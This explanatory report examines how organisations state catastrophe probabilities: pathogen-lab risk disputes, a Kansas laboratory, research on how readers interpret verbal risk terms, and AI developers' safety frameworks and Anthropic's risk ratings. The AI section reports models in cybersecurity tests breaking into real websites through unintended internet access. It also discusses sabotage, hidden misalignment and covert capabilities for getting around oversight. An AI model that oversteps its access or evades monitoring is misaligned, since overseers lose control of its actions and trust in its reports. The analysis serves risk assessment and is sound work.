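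In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, of Johns Hopkins University, used accident records to estimate that a laboratory doing such work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. This meant between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied in 2015 that a pandemic would occur once in 33 billion years. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, set out the infection rates each side had used. The table adds the chance that an infection becomes a pandemic. Fouchier's value for this follows from his other two figures, if the 33 billion years refers to his whole laboratory.

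| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per laboratory-year that a worker is infected | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the infection becomes a pandemic | 5 to 60 percent | About 1 in 33,000 |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 billion |

The final estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 30 million, of which the infection rates account for a factor of 2,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby took their rate from US government data on laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Fouchier thought these laboratories were a poor guide to his own. *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) describes the extra precautions in his laboratory. Staff worked in pairs when handling animals, wore protective masks, kept the virus in closed cabinets and had a vaccine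 against the same H5N1 virus. Fouchier also noted that no laboratory had confirmed an influenza infection or release in decades.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered the last point with the 3/N rule in *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*. A record of 1,000 laboratory-years without an infection would show only that the rate was probably below 3 in 1,000, which does not exclude their figure. To support a rate of 1 in a million, Fouchier would have needed about 3 million laboratory-years without an infection. They added that laboratories in many countries fail to report infections, and that accidental infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan.

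The remaining gap, a factor of at least 1,600, comes from different assumptions about what happens after an infection. Fouchier assumed that an infected worker would already be vaccinated, would take antiviral drugs and would go into quarantine. These measures would greatly reduce the danger if someone noticed the infection in time. Klotz was concerned with infections that nobody detects or reports, where quarantine doesn't help. In one illustration, he multiplied a 3 in 10,000 chance of such an infection by a 10 percent chance that it would become a pandemic, which gives a 3 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic. If the pandemic killed 140 million people, that would be 4,200 expected deaths.

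Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, objected that Klotz had not justified how he adjusted the figures for safety measures. Fouchier was right that this was the main difficulty, but it affects his own estimate more, because his estimate depends on a much larger adjustment. His precautions might also fail together, since a tired or badly trained team could neglect several at once, just as the tsunami disabled 12 generators.

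The accident record also has serious uncertainties. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought hours worked were a better measure of exposure than the number of people with access to a laboratory, since some of those people are rarely there. At laboratories run by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1 percent per full-time year. With only three infections, the true rate could be anywhere between 0.2 and 2.8 percent. Multiplying that rate by a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection causes a pandemic gives a range of 0.01 to 1.7 percent, a factor of about 170. If the number of deaths is uncertain by a factor of 100, expected deaths are uncertain by a factor of about 17,000. This calculation uses the extreme value at every step. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the factor falls to about 350.

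Even so, the lowest of these results is far above Fouchier's. The total risk also depends on how many laboratories do the work. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani argued that a moderately sized research programme would pose substantial risks even on optimistic assumptions. At 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 percent chance of at least one infection and a 1 to 11 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

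### Ratios, and a laboratory in Kansas

The US government hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess such experiments. Its 2016 report concentrated on relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than a natural one. Gryphon judged that the data on laboratory accidents, especially human error, were too poor to produce reliable absolute probabilities. A ratio avoids some of this problem because the unknown accident rate cancels out if the same staff handle both viruses in the same way.

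Critics objected that a ratio does not show how large the danger is. An experiment that makes a risk ten times worse matters a great deal if the risk was 1 in 10,000, but hardly matters if it was 1 in 100 billion. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, describes Lipsitch and his co-authors' view that an experiment's benefits must outweigh its risks, and that reviewers should compare those benefits with what safer research could achieve. Reviewers cannot weigh a ratio against a number of lives saved, so Gryphon's approach was better suited to deciding which experiments needed the most care than to deciding whether to allow them.

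In a 2010 risk assessment, the Department of Homeland Security gave absolute figures for the risk from a laboratory it planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas, to study animal diseases. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment and pointed out that its estimates implied a nearly 70 percent chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection during the laboratory's 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The same risk looks far less alarming when expressed as a yearly chance of 2.4 percent. The committee thought the true risks and costs could well be significantly higher.

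The department then revised its plans and cut the 50-year figure more than 600-fold, to 0.11 percent. In 2012 a second committee of the Research Council criticised the new estimate for relying on optimistic and unsupported rates of human error. Better engineering may well have made the laboratory much safer, but nobody has a record long enough to support the new figure, which amounts to about 1 in 45,000 a year. Because the department had published its estimates, the committees could see which assumptions had changed and dispute them.

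American policy on pathogen research has not required anyone to publish the probability of a pandemic. A federal policy due to take effect in May 2025 required institutions to weigh the risks and benefits of certain experiments and plan how to reduce the risks. That month, an executive order told agencies to replace the policy and suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. The order also called for the public to be told which research programmes were affected. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, had asked the government to publish its reviews before such experiments went ahead, which would at least let outsiders examine the reasoning.

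### When a record can correct an official figure

A few accidents can discredit a very low estimate long before any record could confirm it, as with NASA's figure for the Shuttle. Areva's claimed rate implies less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown in the EPR design's first 1,000 reactor-years, so a meltdown in that period would cast doubt on the claim. But supporting the claim by experience alone would take about 4 million reactor-years without a meltdown, which would take a fleet of 400 EPRs more than 10,000 years.

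Accidents count against an estimate only if they happened in similar conditions. Chernobyl is weak evidence about an American reactor, and an infection in an ordinary laboratory is weak evidence about a laboratory with better protection. But an organisation that excludes accidents elsewhere has to show that its own precautions make such accidents less likely, and neither Areva nor Fouchier had a long enough record to show this.

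Even with a good accident record, outsiders can usually check only the first part of the calculation. The infection data make Fouchier's rate hard to believe, but they do not show whether a worker infected with a virus that has never circulated among people has a 5 percent or a 60 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Outsiders have to estimate that chance from models of how disease spreads, which may be wrong.

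The method also depends on someone keeping and publishing the records. Raju was surprised to find that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, had no comprehensive list of core damage accidents, so he started from a list compiled by two other researchers. According to Wheatley and colleagues, French operators report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, but few if any appear in the agency's public database.

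## How readers understand verbal and numerical statements of risk

Many reasons for withholding a numerical estimate depend on predictions about how people would react to it. CERN's defenders expect the public to hear "very small" as a warning, the Japanese government expected its worst-case scenario to cause excessive worry, and many organisations fear losing trust if they admit how uncertain they are. Psychologists have tested some of these predictions, mostly using climate forecasts and official statistics.

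### What "very unlikely" means to a reader

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses seven standard phrases for probability and prints a table defining them. "Very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these phrases as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60 percent of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, another could also open the IPCC's table by clicking a button, and two more saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

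| Phrase | IPCC's definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without a numerical range, readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely". Readers also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent.

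Adding the range roughly halved the median estimate for "very unlikely", but at least half the readers still gave a figure above the stated 10 percent limit. Some may have misread the sentences. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, and a reader who missed it might have answered 90 percent for that sentence and 5 percent for each of the other two, which averages 33 percent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

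A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, says that people in all 25 samples took the IPCC's probability phrases to mean values closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where he works. Participants who could open the table of definitions did so only about one time in eight. Putting the numerical range in the sentence with the phrase raised the share of estimates that fitted the IPCC's definitions from 27 to 40 percent.

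The IPCC's overlapping definitions are partly to blame. A 5 percent chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 924 people using the US intelligence agencies' scale, whose ranges do not overlap ("very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent). When participants saw only the phrases, 59 percent of their best estimates fell in the right range, compared with 82 percent when the range followed each phrase in brackets. A link to a table of the ranges helped much less, because fewer than half the people given one clicked on it. An AI developer that rates a risk "very low" and defines the phrase in another document should expect the same problem.

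Estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" also varied more, with standard deviations of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Readers therefore interpret the phrases that organisations use for small risks less consistently than the phrases for likely events.

Writers may not notice that readers interpret a phrase differently, because people assume that everyone else understands it as they do. Budescu calls this an "illusion of communication". After the multinational study came out, N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told SciDev.Net reporters Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the wording and none had seriously objected. The lack of serious objections doesn't show that they understood it as intended, because a policymaker who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33 percent has no reason to object.

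Writers can also get used to giving numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its verbal forecasts for eight years. Staff resisted at first because a percentage might look like a scientific measurement. The unit's Alan Barnes reported that staff got used to the numbers and that people paid more attention to the analysts' judgments.

### Probabilities far below one percent

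Most of these experiments used probabilities much larger than those in a typical catastrophe estimate. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 percent, so it includes both a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in a billion chance of disaster. Budescu recommends changing the IPCC's definitions to match how people ordinarily use the words. This would probably reduce misunderstanding, but it would make "very unlikely" cover a wider range, and a risk assessor needs finer distinctions at that end of the scale.

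The health literature suggests that people greatly overestimate small risks described in words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people on average took "rare" to mean a 10 percent risk. In European drug leaflets, "rare" describes a side effect that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, so someone who reads it as 10 percent overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

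People who use avalanche forecasts seem to make a similar mistake. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 320 users of the Scottish forecast how likely a person was to trigger an avalanche when crossing a large, steep slope. When the official danger was "low", the median answer was 5 percent among users and 2 percent among 19 professional forecasters. The researchers' rough estimate, averaged over all danger levels, was 0.1 percent. The survey accepted only whole percentages, so people could not have answered 0.1 percent, but they could have answered 1 percent.

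The forecasters also disagreed about what "likely" means. More than half thought that "triggering is likely" meant a chance of 50 percent or less, and one put it at 8 percent. Ebert and colleagues suggest that some forecasters consider even a 10 percent chance high when the result could be fatal. A reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell whether the writer means that the event will probably happen or that the chance is high for something so dangerous.

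Readers can also struggle with numerical risks. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman (2001) asked people to judge the safety of chemical plants with different small probabilities of a deadly accident. People had trouble telling a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million until the researchers gave them detailed comparisons with more familiar risks, such as car accidents.

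Fear can make people even less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect" and thinks it can lead governments to spend too much on frightening but unlikely dangers.

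This is some of the best evidence for saying nothing about a risk. If people react to a 1 percent chance of a shock almost as strongly as to near certainty, they may also react to a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe as though it were much larger. But this is an equally good reason not to use a verbal rating. Someone told that a disaster is "very unlikely" still imagines the disaster and has to guess its probability, and will probably guess far too high. Saying nothing avoids this only if nobody else mentions the danger. For a danger that people already discuss, the evidence favours publishing the number with a range and some comparisons.

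### Uncertainty and trust

Organisations also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in Britain. In one experiment, participants read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

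The researchers combined four of the experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. A numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in the people who produced it by 0.03. A verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its producers by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 visitors to the BBC News website read a real article about unemployment, and adding a range had no detectable effect on trust in either the number or the statisticians. Admitting uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments.

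These results have held up fairly well. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 10,519 people using COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 studies and reports that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies had found no effect.

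People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is zero. In research by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, cited by van der Bles and colleagues, some people thought that giving a range made an agency look honest and competent, and others thought the reverse. The kind of uncertainty may matter too. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly reduced it, by 0.12. The second result is more relevant to catastrophe estimates, since experts' figures for AI or pathogen research can differ by orders of magnitude.

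Readers' trust also depends on who reveals the uncertainty. In a 2022 study by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke, summarised by Torres Vera in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, people thought researchers were more objective when the researchers disclosed uncertainty in their own work, but trusted the work less when outside scientists pointed it out. An organisation that withholds its doubts therefore risks losing trust if a critic reveals them.

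Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust in an organisation that later changes its mind. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people a fictitious announcement by a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the finding changed, the authority lost less trust if it had mentioned the uncertainty in the announcement. Brookhaven might have found it easier to withdraw its "comfortable margin" if it had described the weak points of the lunar argument from the start.

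### Whether people panic

Disaster sociologists usually reserve the word "panic" for frantic flight in which people ignore others or endanger themselves. Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for more than half a century, concluded that such flight is rare. People in danger are usually frightened, but they look for information and help their families and neighbours. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argue in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials' fear of panic can do harm by leading them to withhold information that people need to protect themselves.

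People may still react more strongly than officials want. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. A telephone survey for the NRC, led by Cynthia Flynn, estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles left. Most left in an orderly way, so this was not panic as sociologists define it. It still partly supports the Japanese officials' worry in 2011, because even calm drivers can block a road. But many of those who left cited confusing information as one reason, which suggests that saying less would not have kept them at home.

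Outside emergencies, fear of panic is a poor reason to withhold a catastrophe estimate. If a laboratory reports a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of starting a pandemic, nobody has to flee, and people are more likely to write to politicians, go to court or oppose the laboratory's licence. The Atomic Energy Commission had reason to expect this reaction to WASH-740. An organisation may disagree with its opponents, but calling their opposition panic assumes that they are wrong about whether the risk is acceptable.

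### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments tests what happens when an organisation publishes its own estimate of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the present, such as the number of tigers in India, and acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to handle. The statisticians in their BBC experiment were already well trusted and were not responsible for the unemployment they measured, whereas a company assessing its own product would probably start with less trust. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* adds that little is known about how people respond to doubts about the quality of the evidence, which are often the main doubts about a catastrophe estimate. Participants also read a short text only once, without seeing a hostile newspaper's interpretation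 of it.

Researchers could test the case for withholding estimates more directly. They could show people a news article about a planned pathogen laboratory and randomly vary what its operator says about the chance of an accident killing at least a million people in the next ten years. The operator would give no probability, call the chance "very low", give a number, or give the number with a range and comparisons. The number would be 1 in 1,000 for some people and 1 in a million for others. Half of each group would then read a hostile article that leads with the death toll. If the operator had not given a number, the hostile article would also reveal that the operator had calculated one and kept it private.

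Each participant then writes down an estimate of the risk, rates their trust in the operator, and says whether the laboratory should open. The researchers ask again a month later. With about 700 people in each of the twelve groups, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between any two groups. Van der Bles and colleagues found an effect of that size for trust in numbers. Another version could replace the million deaths with human extinction, to test whether people stop distinguishing between probabilities when the harm is that large.

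The case for withholding the estimate would be stronger if people opposed the laboratory equally at risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, even when given comparisons, and if the operator that gave no number kept more trust after the hostile article. It would be weaker if people opposed the laboratory less at the lower risk, or if the operator that published its number kept more trust.

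## What AI developers publish, and what the law requires them to show

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish documents about the catastrophes their AI models might cause. None of the safety frameworks described below gives a probability that one will happen.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a new model and gives the test results. Anthropic's risk reports cover its models together, including some that only its own staff can use.

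### Thresholds, pass marks and ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests its models' skill in three areas (biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research) and decides whether each model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level. A High model could make an existing route to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open a new route. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

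In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta first describes a catastrophe, then asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause it. If the model would, and safeguards cannot prevent this, Meta says it will stop development.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) does contain numbers, but they are pass marks. A model has to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in xAI's tests. It also has to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Neither figure is the chance of a disaster, which also depends on how many people make dangerous requests and what they can do with the answers.

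| Developer | Document | Form of the public conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) and risk reports | Verbal rating for each threat |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Whether a model has reached High or Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Whether a model has reached a critical capability level |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe |
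| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Whether a model passes set test scores |

A threshold judgment covers only what a model could do, which is just part of the risk. Suppose two companies each announce that their model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. If safeguards fail against 1 in 100 terrorists at the first company and 1 in 100,000 at the second, the second model is a thousand times less dangerous, but the announcements look the same.

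The judgment itself may also be uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. A company could say it "cannot rule out" something it thinks has a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of being true.

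### Five ratings in ten months

Anthropic's reports come closest to a catastrophe estimate, because they rate the risk that remains after safeguards. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice exercise. It examined the danger of "sabotage", in which a model acts on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because "safety case" might have implied that they had met a level of risk set in advance, when they were only describing the level they thought existed.

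Anthropic has since rated this risk four more times. It now calls the danger "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low", but higher than for earlier models |
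| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low", corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "Low" |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the 186-page August document, the commentator thezvi did not think that "very low", "low" and "medium" had strict definitions, and called the conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) found that the risk from Mythos Preview was higher than for earlier models but still "very low". Readers cannot tell from that rating whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

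In June, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk in the executive summary of a system card from "low" to "very low", to match a later section of the same document. Seven weeks later, the August report raised the rating to "low". The June change corrected a drafting error and the August change was a considered judgment, but a reader comparing the summaries would see the same two ratings in both cases. If "very low" had meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" had meant 1 in 1,000, an editor might have noticed the June mistake before publication.

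Anthropic gives numbers for some of the evidence. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company had an older model read each of its training exercises and score it from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power. No exercise scored above 18, excluding a few for which the scoring failed. But the scale has no unit, so a score of 18 does not mean an 18 percent probability.

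### What the February ratings left undefined

In February 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first full report under a new version of its policy. The report rates four threats. It rates the risks from sabotage and from the production of known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", and the risk that AI will automate research and dangerously speed up technical progress as "very low". It rates new types of chemical or biological weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

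The last rating is the highest, even though Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced team make such weapons. The word "low" seems to reflect both how likely the company thinks the harm is and how little it knows, and a reader can't separate the two. A numerical range could show the uncertainty separately, because 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 indicates more uncertainty than 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000.

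The harm is also hard to estimate. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Sabotage would usually contribute to such a catastrophe indirectly, so the report concentrates on sabotage that would greatly raise the chance of one, for example by half or more. It does not give the chance without sabotage, so an outsider who knew the probability of sabotage still could not calculate the expected harm. If the chance without sabotage were 2 percent, an increase of half would add 1 percentage point, and if it were 20 percent, it would add 10. For a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people, sabotage that occurred would therefore add 80 million expected deaths in the first case and 800 million in the second.

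The February report also distinguishes between two risks: the risk Anthropic adds to that from other companies' models, and the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The first could be small simply because rivals are equally dangerous, so someone who wants to know whether AI is safe enough needs the second.

### Why the rating rose in August

In a later system card, Anthropic says the change from "very low" to "low" reflects "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. During some of these tests, models had internet access that the company had not intended, and on three occasions they broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI, according to thezvi.

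The August report nevertheless says that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Raising the rating can be consistent with that statement, as the formula for argument failure shows. Suppose a company calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000 if its argument is sound, and thinks the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument is unsound. If it is 99 percent confident in the argument, the total risk is about 1 in 5,000. If an incident lowers that confidence to 90 percent, the total risk rises to about 1 in 900, even though nobody has found a flaw in the argument.

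The incidents may have been more damaging than that. Part of the case for safety is that Anthropic monitors its models and would notice if they misbehaved. In these tests it did not notice at first, which is direct evidence against that premise. Anthropic might answer that it monitors everyday use differently from tests, but it would then need to show that the everyday monitoring is better.

One of the February ratings was wrong for a simpler reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of the company's traffic between May 2025 and April 2026 lacked filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons. The February report's writers did not know this. The company found the mistake within six months of publication, and the August report raised the rating for known types of weapon from "very low" to "low".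 Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, which is also a documented argument failure.

Readers can easily lose track of such changes. The ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published the day after the report itself, says the rating for automated research "stays" at "low", but the February table lists it as "very low". Either this rating also rose, or the commentator confused the two ratings.

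### A formula filled in with words

The August report sets out misalignment risk as a sum, much as a probabilistic risk assessment would. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the structure. The total has three parts: risk from eight pathways that Anthropic analysed, risk from pathways it did not think of, and risk from people or AI models deliberately making a model misaligned. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* then divides the first part by type of misalignment, and the risk from each type is:

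chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For misalignment that Anthropic has already observed, the chance is "high", and the unprevented share and the harm are both "low". For hidden misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour in most situations, the chance is "very low", the unprevented share is "somewhat low", and the harm has no rating.

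Readers can't multiply words like "low" and "high" without assigning them numbers, and small differences in those numbers compound. Suppose harm is measured as a fraction of one full catastrophe and "high" means certain. If "low" means a tenth, known misalignment contributes 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent of a catastrophe. If "low" means a hundredth, it contributes 0.01 percent. A tenfold disagreement about "low" changes the result a hundredfold because the word enters the calculation twice.

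Adding up Anthropic's verbal risk ratings produces a problem that thezvi noticed. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than any one part of it. If "low" means the same thing throughout, the total was at least "low" before anyone considered the incidents, so the arguments could not have supported "very low". Anthropic may have used the word more loosely for the parts than for the total. Without definitions, outsiders can't tell whether the error is in the reasoning or the wording.

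Many of the terms also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight). Anthropic infers that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because it has not seen any, and this inference is much weaker if models can hide it. The report acknowledges that several other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities did. Several arguments about a collider have the same weakness when they share an assumption.

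### Who can read the blacked-out parts

The wording of the ratings is public, but some of the evidence is not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company redact a risk report to obey the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy, and does not limit redactions to these reasons. The company promises to disclose where each redaction is and to try to justify it briefly. According to the Opus 4.6 report, the redacted text either might help people misuse a model or was commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public.

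At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report without redactions, and most other staff receive a lightly redacted version. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company. An outside reviewer, when there is one, sees everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. The reviewer publishes an opinion on the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions, but may not reveal confidential details.

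This is better than what the public had for the Oconee dam, where the NRC blacked out its own estimate of the dam's failure rate and no independent reviewer published a view on whether it should have. But not every Anthropic report needs an external review. Anthropic must arrange one, in public or in private, if the Trust asks for it. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and its redactions are so important that readers of the public version could not meaningfully decide whether they agree with it. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has that capability, and in August it concluded that none did. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to publish a heavily redacted report on a less capable model without outside review, unless the Trust asks for one.

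Outsiders have reviewed some of the reports anyway. METR and an internal team read the redacted text of the pilot report, and Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to thezvi. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI values the reports for their transparency but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

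There is no evidence that Anthropic has calculated a probability of catastrophe and redacted it. The policy requires an analysis of each threat, an overall assessment and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risk, all of which can be written without a number. However, Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", which does not match the table, since it contains only words.

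On automated research, the August report says that the probabilities are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". This could mean that staff wrote down figures and disagreed, or that they never wrote any down. If they had figures, publishing the range would have shown readers how much the staff disagreed.

### What investors read

Anthropic's prospectus for potential shareholders warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters, which saw the document. This warning is compatible with describing the risk as "low", though it sounds far more alarming.

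The risk report covers models that already exist, while a share's value depends on models the company has yet to build. A small yearly risk also adds up over the years an investor might hold the shares. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, most people would accept calling it "low" for the next six months, but over a decade it would come to almost 10 percent.

American securities rules require a company's prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size, so even a very unlikely catastrophe may belong in the prospectus. Lawyers therefore tend to include every serious danger they can think of. They do not have to say how likely each one is, and the same warning could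 be appropriate for a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, so investors learn almost nothing from it about the level of risk.

Anthropic gives the public a rating, investors a warning, and reviewers much of the underlying evidence. It is not known to give any of them its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The only figures available to outsiders come from individuals. Chief executive Dario Amodei, for example, has said 25 percent, but that is not an estimate of the risk from Anthropic's present models.

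### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. In principle, "material" sets a minimum probability, but the Act does not specify it.

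This threshold of harm is much lower than the one in Anthropic's reports, where the company states that it does not use the legal definition. An accident that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under the California Act but would not come close to threatening human existence. Readers therefore can't treat a "low" rating in a risk report as the company's assessment of catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

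The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft. When they release a new model of this kind, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. They can redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kinds of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

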